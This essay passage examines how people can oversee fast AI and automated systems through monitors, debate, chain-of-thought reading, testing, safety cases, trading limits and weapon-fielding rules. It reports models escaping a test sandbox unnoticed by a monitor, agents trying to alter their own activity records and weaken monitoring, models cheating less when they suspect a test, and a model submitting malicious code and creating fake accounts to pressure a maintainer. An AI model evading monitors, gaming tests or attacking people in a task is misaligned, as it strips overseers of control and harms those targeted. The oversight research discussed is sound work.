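The result for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. It is far higher than the results for the other games, but random play almost never wins those. The estimates generally fall further as the gap in ability widens.

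In every game except Backdoor Code, general ability helped the overseer more than the deceiver. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable models were no better at disguising a working backdoor, though they produced one more often. This somewhat supports the idea that fooling a monitor can be harder than building a system, but not when the monitor is much less capable than the system it monitors.

The percentages do not reliably show how well real monitors would work. Engels and colleagues calculated them from fitted curves, the models were instructed to deceive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although one corrupted checker could corrupt all the later ones.

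*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) compared human and AI judges. It accounted for what judges believed before the debate, since a judge who already knew the answer would make any method look good. Debate helped people correct their mistakes, but listening to a single expert did not, and accuracy with the expert went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop could be due to chance.

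Debate helped human judges more dependably than machine judges, but people cannot follow a debate about each of a million actions a day. A system that is both fast and complex would usually need a machine as the judge, which makes it harder to solve both problems at once.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this text may find a harmful plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that such monitors did better than those that saw only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped. Monitoring the chain of thought depends on models having to write down the reasoning that matters.

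In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), states that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any steps. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had previously tested could solve problems that would take longer than about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

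Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. Its usual safeguards were switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions.

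Developers report the same trend. According to The Stack, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. The Stack also quoted Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that monitoring this reasoning "has no good substitute now". 凤凰网科技 reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning still showed what they were doing, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with it.

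AISI still considers monitors useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A monitor's record can therefore go out of date with the next model, so a company that measured a 5% miss rate in spring can't assume the same rate for the system it installs in autumn.

### What is left for people

Under this arrangement, people choose what the monitor looks for, how readily it raises an alarm and what it may block without human approval. They also have to check whether the monitor works. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent running out of control, and can themselves be trusted. A first pilot with OpenAI is under way.

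Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Choosing standards and auditing monitors can meet that definition. Auditors don't have to work as fast as the monitor, which must keep up with the system. They can take a month to plant harmful actions among harmless ones and count how many the monitor catches, then tighten its rules or withdraw the system. This gives them the knowledge and power that meaningful oversight requires, though they oversee the system's general behaviour rather than each decision. People who set a threshold once and never measure what gets past it lack that knowledge and power.

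An audit can reveal only the errors that people can recognise when they have enough time. A bank hears from its customers about fraudulent payments that its monitor missed, so it can count them and adjust. Chan and colleagues propose that companies similarly review past automated AI research to see how well their oversight performed, but they rank this among the most laborious of their measures. If a flaw in that research is too subtle for any expert to recognise, the reviewers will not count it as a miss, and the monitor will look better than it is.

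## Oversight during development and testing

People who develop and test a system can work at their own pace. An engineer can replay a decision with one detail changed and show the result to a colleague who disagrees. Testers can examine thousands of decisions together and find faults that no single case would reveal. They could have used old patient records to find the Epic Sepsis Model's faults before any hospital switched it on.

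### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener came close to recommending this in 1960. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the purpose they want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man asks a wish-granting talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official tells him that his son has died in the machinery at work and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

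Wiener's more practical example was a machine that learns when to launch missiles in a nuclear war. Its developers could not train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to use a war game instead. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine could win under those rules while sacrificing the nation's survival.

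Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the checkers program that had impressed Wiener, replied in *Science* that September. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will. He said its apparent intentions are those "of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel kept to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981) still accused people who shared Wiener's fears of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

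Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines having a will, though Samuel may well have been right that they don't have one. A machine that does exactly what its programmers specified is still dangerous if they specified the wrong war game. Knowing that everything a machine does follows from its instructions also doesn't help an overseer much. Samuel wrote the rules by which his program learned, and it still learned to beat him. A person can know a machine's instructions without knowing what they will lead it to do, just as a person can know the axioms of geometry but very few of the theorems that follow from them.

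Systems that learn from examples create a problem for both Wiener and Samuel. Developers specify an objective and a training process, and training then adjusts the system's internal settings until it scores well. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes the outer objectives that designers define from the inner objectives that a trained system optimises. Suppose developers train a model to recognise pneumonia, and most of the sick patients in their data come from one hospital, which prints a label in the corner of its scans. The model can score well by reading the label. The developers wanted it to recognise pneumonia and set that as its objective, which meets Wiener's condition, but it learned to identify the hospital instead. It is also hard to describe reading the label as an intention of the programmers, as Samuel's principle would require.

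Such surprises may become more common as models grow. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) notes that larger models develop patterns of behaviour that nobody explicitly trained.

People can also be sure of a purpose and wrong about it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that an intention may be irrational or misinformed even when clearly expressed. A bank that asks only for fewer defaults may get a model that refuses nearly everyone without a long credit history. The bank's managers can discover that mistake by arguing about what they want before anyone builds the model, but somebody has to examine a trained model to discover that it reads labels.

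### What developers decide

Besides the objective, developers choose the data a system learns from, the errors they will tolerate and the limits on what it may do. In the pneumonia example, they could remove the shortcut by cropping the scans or collecting them from many hospitals.

Deciding which errors to tolerate can come down to choosing one number. Suppose the developers of a cancer model count a missed cancer as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The model should then flag every patient whose risk is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If they count it as only 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 5%, and fewer healthy people have further tests but more cancers go undetected. Doctors and patients can settle which number is right, though more computing power can't, and they have months to debate it during development.

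Developers can limit what a system does, for example by capping a trading program's losses or barring a coding agent from deleting a live system. They also have to decide what a system does when it requests permission and gets no answer. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a hypothetical drone that predicts its target will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and asks an operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants. The public then debates whether the operator had meaningful control, which the institute calls the wrong question. It would be better to ask who allowed the drone to fire without an answer, since the people who could have prevented that had far longer than 15 seconds to act.

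Lena Trabucco has written a series of articles for *International Law Studies* on who makes such decisions during a weapon's life. She explains in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* that engineers choose the learning technique, compile and clean the data, and design the operator's display, and that each choice has legal consequences. Unrepresentative data, for example, could make a weapon systematically misidentify targets. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances, and Trabucco argues that they can't do this without scrutinising the design. If lawyers are not involved from the beginning, engineers decide legal questions as if they were technical ones.

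Designers can also decide at which points operators will have input. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, want weapons to have modes that require human input at specific steps of the targeting cycle. The drone's designers had also included a step for human input. Such steps help only if they leave the operator enough time.

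Speed does not hinder any of these decisions. The officer whose ship was under missile attack had 15 seconds, but the designers of the ship's defences can simulate the same attack a thousand times and take an afternoon to discuss the results. Opacity is still a problem, because developers may not know what a trained network responds to even after months with full access to it. They will find the label in the corner only if they think to look for it, or if the model fails on scans without it. For opaque systems, people therefore have to rely heavily on tests, which can show whether an answer is right without showing how the system reached it.

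### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually take as their upper bound the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

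A system that makes a million decisions a day could pass 30,000 trials without an error and still fail 100 times a day. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, testers would need three million clean trials. A fast machine might run them in an hour, but someone or something has to check the answers. If an expert needs three minutes to judge each case, 30,000 cases take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, and three million take more than 70 years. Tests on this scale are practical mainly where the right answers are already recorded, as in old medical records, or where a program can check the system's answers.

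For rare events, there may be too few cases to measure a model's miss rate precisely. The REDMOD study had scans from only 219 patients with cancer. Even if the model had detected all of those cancers, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 1.4%.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers of a self-driving car could turn ten traffic scenes into 30,000 trials by varying the weather and the colour of the cars. If the self-driving car handles every version of a scene the same way, they have effectively run only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

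The bound also doesn't show which cases the system would fail on. A system that fails once in 10,000 decisions may fail at random, or it may fail every time on one kind of case that makes up 0.01% of the total. Testers can look for the second kind of fault by constructing difficult cases, which may reveal it in an afternoon. These tests can't give a failure rate for ordinary use, where cases aren't chosen for their difficulty, so testers also need to test the system on ordinary cases.

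### Changed conditions and later updates

All this assumes that the system will be used in conditions like those in the test. Suppose a camera system misidentifies 0.1% of objects by day and 5% at night. If 1% of the test images show night scenes, its error rate in the test will be about 0.15%. If 30% of its work in actual use is at night, the same system will have an error rate of about 1.6%, more than ten times as high.

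Testers can protect users from this by reporting day and night results separately, but each condition needs its own set of trials. In war the enemy can also choose the conditions, and an enemy who discovered the weakness would attack at night, when the rate is 5%. Wiener expected the techniques of nuclear war to change so quickly that any experience would be out of date before there was enough of it to learn from. Trabucco likewise writes in Just Security that no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against adversaries who adapt.

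Users can avoid some failures if developers tell them what the tests covered. Davidovic suggests that users who care mainly about safety may only need to know the common ways a system fails, so that they know when not to trust it. Others need to know about the training data, so that they can anticipate poor performance in a new environment. The night-time failures would do much less harm if the people who set the limits for a particular use knew about them.

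A test result also applies only to the version that people tested. In July 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts. Knight Capital's disaster also began with an update. If repeating the tests takes 1,500 hours of expert time, a company that updates its system every week would need about 38 experts working full-time on testing.

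Most companies will test some updates less thoroughly than others, so they need a way to decide which ones need thorough testing. Trabucco wants armed forces to test updated weapons and, if necessary, to repeat the legal review of those that have changed substantially. But a small change can have large effects, as happened when the CrowdStrike update changed the software's configuration and when Knight's technician missed one server out of eight.

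### Models that suspect a test

Changed conditions and careless updates can cause problems in any software, but an AI model that can reason about its own situation may also suspect that it is being tested. UK AISI calls it *evaluation awareness* when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. In December 2026, AISI reported results from an alignment test, which examines whether a model behaves as people intend. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test.

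Test results become misleading when a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior and is more common in tests than in real use. If the suspicion doesn't change its behavior, or is just as common in real use, the results could still be a fair guide. The 96% figure therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the results are wrong.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, looked for such a change in behaviour. The experiment placed models in a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work. But if the difference is real, a test that Fable 5.2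 recognises as a test could understate its cheating almost fivefold.

The problem affects more than one company's models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research had found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect such tests. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

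Researchers usually look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was often aware of a test without saying so, so counts based on written reasoning are likely to be too low.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, as in the AISI cybersecurity test of July 2026, in which agents acted against real people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access switched on, and went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs. In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world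 harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

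Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers against excusing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model believed nobody was real. The July incident supports this advice, because a model that wrongly takes real people for simulated ones could make the same mistake in ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only out of caution. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes researchers who could no longer easily tell whether a model was aligned or performing for an evaluator.

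More realistic tests should help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also measured how well the models could distinguish such a test from real use. Ideally, testers would do this every time, because a clean result means much more if the model could not tell the difference. But if models get better at recognising tests, testers will have to keep making their simulations more realistic.

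### Tuning the operator

If a person will approve a system's decisions, developers should test the two together, because a good model with a confusing display may perform badly. Davidovic agrees, but argues that such tests can gradually take away the operator's control. When the pair makes too many mistakes, developers often adjust the display or the operator's training until operators reliably choose what the developers consider the right outcome, which usually means accepting the machine's judgement.

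Her example is a system that estimates better than people do how likely an object is to be a legitimate target. During tests, the staff keep distrusting it when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one, or when lights flash in the corner of the screen. The developers remove the misleading information. The staff then rely on the system much more often, and a later check shows that they were right to. Davidovic doubts that such operators have much meaningful control.

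Whether the change removed the operators' judgement or improved it depends partly on what the developers hid. Operators lose nothing when the display hides flashing lights, because the lights are not evidence about the target. But something that looks like a school bus may actually be one, and if the display hides it, the operator has no reason to raise an objection that would save children's lives. The developers could instead have supplied a sharper image, so that the staff could tell a bus from something that resembled one.

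Developers can measure whether a display improves operators' judgement or makes them more compliant if their tests include cases where the system is wrong. Judgement has improved if operators accept more correct identifications without accepting more wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the display has made them more compliant, although their overall score may still go up.

When a system is very accurate, tests can accidentally reward operators for accepting whatever it outputs. If the system makes one error in 1,000 test cases, an operator who accepts everything will be right 99.9% of the time. An operator who catches the error but wrongly rejects five correct identifications will be right only 99.5% of the time. Developers who look only at the overall score will choose the display that leads operators to accept everything, even if the one error was misidentifying a school bus. They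 can avoid this by planting many more errors in the test and giving more weight to the serious ones.

This answers much of Davidovic's objection on safety, but it doesn't answer her point about control. Even with the best display, the operator judges evidence that someone else selected. Trabucco notes that an interface can also hide uncertainty or limit the operator's power to override. Since every display leaves something out, its designers make part of the operator's decision, and they need to record what they removed and why.

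### Why product tests are not enough

Tests support a claim about safety only if passing them would mean the system is safe, and people have to establish that by argument. A safety case is a document that sets out such an argument and the evidence for it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining one that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

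DeepMind argued that a model with hidden aims could cause severe harm only if it could both act as stealthily as the most skilled people and understand its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both abilities. The reviewers praised the tests and the clarity of the argument, but they disputed the premise that severe harm requires both abilities, which no test of Gemini could support. The CrowdStrike update and Knight's router had caused enormous losses without stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change. A model that fails every test of stealth could therefore still be able to do severe harm.

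Knight is the weaker of the two examples because its loss of more than $460 million is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's update easily meets that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both cases show that a test programme can leave out an important route to harm, however well each test is designed. Because both were accidents, they don't show that a model could do such damage deliberately without anyone noticing in time.

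The reviewers also wanted to know how long the safety case would remain valid. Some of the abilities that would undermine it, such as understanding a situation, also make a model more useful, so DeepMind would be working to improve them. The reviewers recommended stating in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

DeepMind also did not explain in enough detail where the model would be used. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android. They could not judge whether the evidence was strong enough for the risk without knowing who would use the model, for what purpose and under whose supervision.

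## Oversight through decisions about fielding

The people who put a tested system to use decide where it may operate, for how long, and on which targets or cases. They also decide how much it may do before someone checks the results, what should make it stop, and when to withdraw it. A trading firm, for example, chooses which shares its program may buy, and how many.

Testers measure how a system performs under a range of conditions, but the people who field it know much more about which conditions it will meet. A site manager who needs the camera system only in daylight, when it misidentifies 0.1% of objects, can avoid its 5% error rate at night by forbidding its use after dark. The manager can do this without understanding how the system recognises objects.

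The manager does have to predict what will happen at the site. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish) lists the ability to predict a system's behaviour, and the effects of its surroundings, as one of six dimensions of human control. Prediction is hard even for someone at the scene. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but it fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. An officer who sets a weapon's limits the evening before has less information than Ramos had.

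Limits also differ in what enforces them. A clock can end a drone's mission after two hours, and a satellite receiver can keep it inside a set area, even if its targeting software fails. But a rule that the drone may attack only tanks depends on that same software to tell a tank from a bus. A limit on targets is more reliable for HARPY, an Israeli weapon that destroys radars, because it homes in on radar signals, which a bus does not emit. However, Davidovic mentions worries that HARPY can't assess what else it would hit, and a radar may be next to a clinic.

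### Settings on a warship

The commander of a ship with the Aegis defence system makes many decisions before any threat appears. Davidovic explains that the commander picks "doctrines", which match different kinds of control to different expected threats, and may vary them depending on where the ship is sailing. Aegis then applies those choices to each threat without waiting for the commander to decide again.

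In this simplified example with invented settings, a ship near a busy air route could face two kinds of missile, one flying at 1,000 metres per second and the other at 280, which is close to the speed of an airliner. The commander lets the ship fire automatically at anything that approaches faster than 600 metres per second, and requires an officer's approval for anything slower. The radar detects each missile at 25 km, and an interceptor needs five seconds to meet it 5 km from the ship. An officer would have only 15 seconds to judge the fast missile but has about 66 seconds for the slow one, so there is time for a person to check the objects that might be airliners.

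On the open ocean, far from any air route, the same commander might let the ship fire at slow objects too. The software and its test results haven't changed, but a slow object is now much less likely to be an airliner.

The settings can still turn out badly. If ten slow missiles arrive together, the officer has less than seven seconds for each. An enemy who learned the threshold could fly missiles at 590 metres per second, so that firing at them would need approval and the officer would have about 29 seconds to decide. Approval doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The captain of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, authorised the shot that brought down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

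### Rules for automated trading

Financial regulators require firms to make some of these decisions in advance. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, that fall outside set limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. The rule does not specify how firms should test their algorithms or shut them off, but FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, recommended both in 2015 guidance.

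The European Union's rules, in force since 2018, are more specific. Firms must test algorithms away from the live market. Before releasing one, they must limit how many products it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and how many trading venues it uses. They must also have safeguards in place while it runs.

| Safeguard | What the software does | What people decide |
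|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects an order whose price, value or volume is out of bounds | Where the bounds lie |
| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | The number, and whether to restart the strategy |
| Real-time alert | Warns staff within five seconds of a relevant event | What should raise an alert, and how to respond |
| Stop function | Cancels orders that have not yet traded | When to use it |

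None of these needs a person to judge a trade. If a firm caps orders at 10,000 shares, an order for a million is rejected immediately, no matter how persuasive the strategy behind it is. A hundred orders for 10,000 shares each would pass, so firms also need a throttle and a limit on the total position. A throttle would probably have stopped Knight Capital's router long before anyone understood the fault.

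The stop function cancels waiting orders but does not undo completed trades, so a firm that has bought a billion dollars' worth of shares by mistake still owns them and may lose more money selling them.

### What a loss cap costs

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay refunds of up to $1,000 each, at most 100 an hour, and a manager checks the total every hour. If separate payment software enforces both limits, the agent can pay out no more than $100,000 before the manager looks, whether it has misread the refund policy, fallen for a fraud or begun to pursue some aim of its own.

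The company could lower the cap to $100 and reduce the maximum loss to $10,000, but staff would then have to handle every refund above $100. Suppose customers request 100 refunds an hour, of which five exceed $1,000 and 60 exceed $100. If staff spend three minutes on each refund they handle, the lower cap raises their work from 15 minutes to three hours for every hour the agent runs. At $30 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, this costs an extra $165,000 a year. Financially, the lower cap is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise lose the full $100,000 nearly twice a year.

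Checking more often is cheaper. If the manager checks every 15 minutes, the maximum falls to $25,000, and three extra two-minute checks an hour cost about $6,000 a year at the same wage.

All these figures assume that the manager notices the problem. If each hourly check has an even chance of catching it, the fault has a one-in-eight chance of going unnoticed through three checks, by which time the company may have lost $300,000 and still be losing money. A daily ceiling of $100,000 would limit the loss whether or not the manager noticed the fault, if the payment software stopped at the ceiling until somebody restarted it. The ceiling would also stop some legitimate refunds on a busy day.

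A cap can measure the wrong thing, such as the price of a trade rather than the possible loss. A program that sells someone the right to buy shares later at a fixed price might collect $1,000 and owe $100,000 if the share price soars. Other harms have no sensible unit to count in, because a leaked medical record can ruin one patient's life and make no difference to another's. A commander can and should limit a drone to two missiles, but two are enough to destroy a school.

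Caps on individual systems also give little protection when many systems act together. If 1,000 companies use the same refund agent and the same flaw affects them all at once, together they could lose $100 million in an hour while each company stays within its cap.

Systems can also cause harm by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010 a program began selling about $4.1 billion of US stock-index futures, contracts tied to the level of the share market. Its user had limited its pace to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume but had set no limit on price or time. US regulators later found that other programs had passed the contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market. Share indices fell by more than 5% within minutes before recovering most of the loss. The limit depended on high volume being a sign of plenty of willing buyers,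 which it wasn't that afternoon.

No single firm could have foreseen this from its own screens. US exchanges now pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly, whichever firms are responsible. Hardly anyone can see the combined activity of AI agents working for different companies in the same way.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy on autonomous weapons relies heavily on decisions about fielding. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The US government explained in 2018 that the word is deliberately flexible because the right level may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

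The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) defines the phrase as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to approve each attack. Someone may assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then works by itself.

Other parts of the directive are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must also reapprove a weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these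 reviews when the military need is urgent.

The directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. Their supervisors have the least time to intervene. The exemption makes more sense as a judgement about place and target than about supervision, because it covers only weapons that defend particular sites, ships or vehicles, and only when they fire at objects, such as incoming missiles. Those limits probably protect bystanders better than a supervisor with 15 seconds does. But an airliner is also an object, so bystanders' safety still depends heavily on how well the weapon and its crew can identify what is approaching.

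Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. The directive gives officials a lot of discretion, because it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and officials have to decide what is acceptable.

The 2023 wording may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. Congress has also been working on rules. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also require a way for people to supervise weapons and end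 an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House committee's draft also called for an updated directive but left more to the Pentagon.

### Who decides what

In an article for the Modern War Institute, the lawyer Trabucco divides judgement across a weapon's life into three stages. Developers set the limits of the weapon's behaviour, operational planners decide whether to use it in a given setting, and operators supervise the attack. Trabucco thinks planning gets too little attention. Planners can send an autonomous weapon to the open sea or an empty desert, where it endangers far fewer civilians than it would in a city.

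In the institute's story of a drone that fired without an answer from its operator, a campaign planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas. The vehicle it was tracking was in a remote area, but 15 seconds from a residential one. If the vehicle was travelling at 54 km/h, it was 225 metres from the houses when the drone requested permission and 15 metres away when the drone fired. A ban on strikes within 500 metres of houses would have ruled out this strike before the drone requested permission. The planner could have marked that limit on a map weeks earlier, without time pressure.

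The directive spreads the duties more widely. The military services design the weapons, test them and certify that operators have had the right training. A separate testing office sets standards for the tests and for the data that the services collect once a weapon is in use. Regional commanders must use each weapon in ways that fit its design, testing and approval, and may not go beyond that approval on their own.

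Dividing the work like this lets each person judge what they know best, but someone has to pass the knowledge on. A developer may know that a camera fails at night, while a planner knows the mission starts at 3 a.m. and an operator sees smoke drifting over the target. All three can do their jobs properly and the weapon can still hit the wrong vehicle. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that responsibility becomes diffuse as autonomy rises and human authority moves into design and authorisation. Their proposals include compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, and logs that auditors can inspect. They don't measure how well these proposals work, and a checkpoint has to give the person at it enough time to think.

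Boardman and McNeish describe a framework that may help organisations find gaps in their controls. It sorts controls into three layers (governance, the people and organisations using the system, and engineering) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). An organisation can write the name of the person responsible in each of the nine boxes. If the boxes for "after" are empty, nobody is responsible for checking whether the planners were right.

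### When the assumptions stop holding

The main weakness of a fielding decision is that it can go out of date. Suppose planners approve a weapon for an area with no civilians, and each day there is a 2% chance that some will move in. If the approval lasts 30 days, there is about a 45% chance that civilians will move in before it expires. If it lasts three days, the chance is about 6%, but someone has to check the area ten times as often.

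Directive 3000.09 sets no date on which an approval lapses, but it requires the services to monitor changes in a weapon's surroundings, data and use. This is better than an expiry date if the monitoring works. Monitoring also needs staff, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds. The Senate draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that one unit could learn that another unit's assumptions had failed.

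An expiry date at least forces somebody to make the decision again. Satellite images had shown signs of a school at the Minab site for about ten years before the strike in February 2026. If entries in the targeting database had lapsed after a year, officers would have had to renew the site's entry about ten times before the war started. They might have renewed it without looking, just as commanders in a hurry reportedly bypassed a warning about old intelligence, but each renewal would have been a chance to catch the error.

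Users can also write their assumptions in a form that a computer can check. For the camera system, a program could track the share of images taken after dark and stop the system if that share exceeds 5%, when the overall error rate would still be only about 0.35%. This check would detect the change in conditions without anyone having to review identifications.

The same method works for a system that nobody understands. In the hypothetical clinic with 1,000 high-risk patients, the pancreatic cancer model REDMOD should flag about 194. If it flags 300, something has changed, perhaps the scanner or the mix of patients, and the clinic can investigate within days instead of waiting a year or more for diagnoses. But the clinic couldn't tell from the count if the model began to miss more cancers while raising as many false alarms as before. It would have to follow up the patients it had cleared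 to find out. Other changes that nobody thought to measure can also go unnoticed until they do harm.

Users have to decide in advance what happens when a limit expires or an alarm sounds. The clinic can go back to ordinary readings by radiologists and lose only the benefit of the model. If a ship's permission for automatic fire lapses during a missile attack, the ship may lose its defence. Requiring an officer's approval instead would hardly help against missiles that leave 15 seconds to respond, so the commander has to review the settings while the ship is still out of range.

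## Whether approving a system covers its individual decisions

A shop manager who approves the rule "no refunds after 30 days" authorises every refusal that follows from it. But the manager has not considered the customer who spent those 30 days in intensive care, and might well have made an exception.

People who approve a system in advance decide whether it should handle a certain kind of case, given how often it will be wrong and how much harm that will do. In real-time oversight, a person judges a single decision, and that judgement can differ from the earlier one. A hospital could reasonably approve REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model, knowing that most of its flags would be false. It would be approving a policy of following up flags, without judging whether any particular patient had cancer.

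Anyone who widens premise 2 so that earlier oversight counts has to show that judging the class is enough, at least sometimes.

### One target, or everyone in the box

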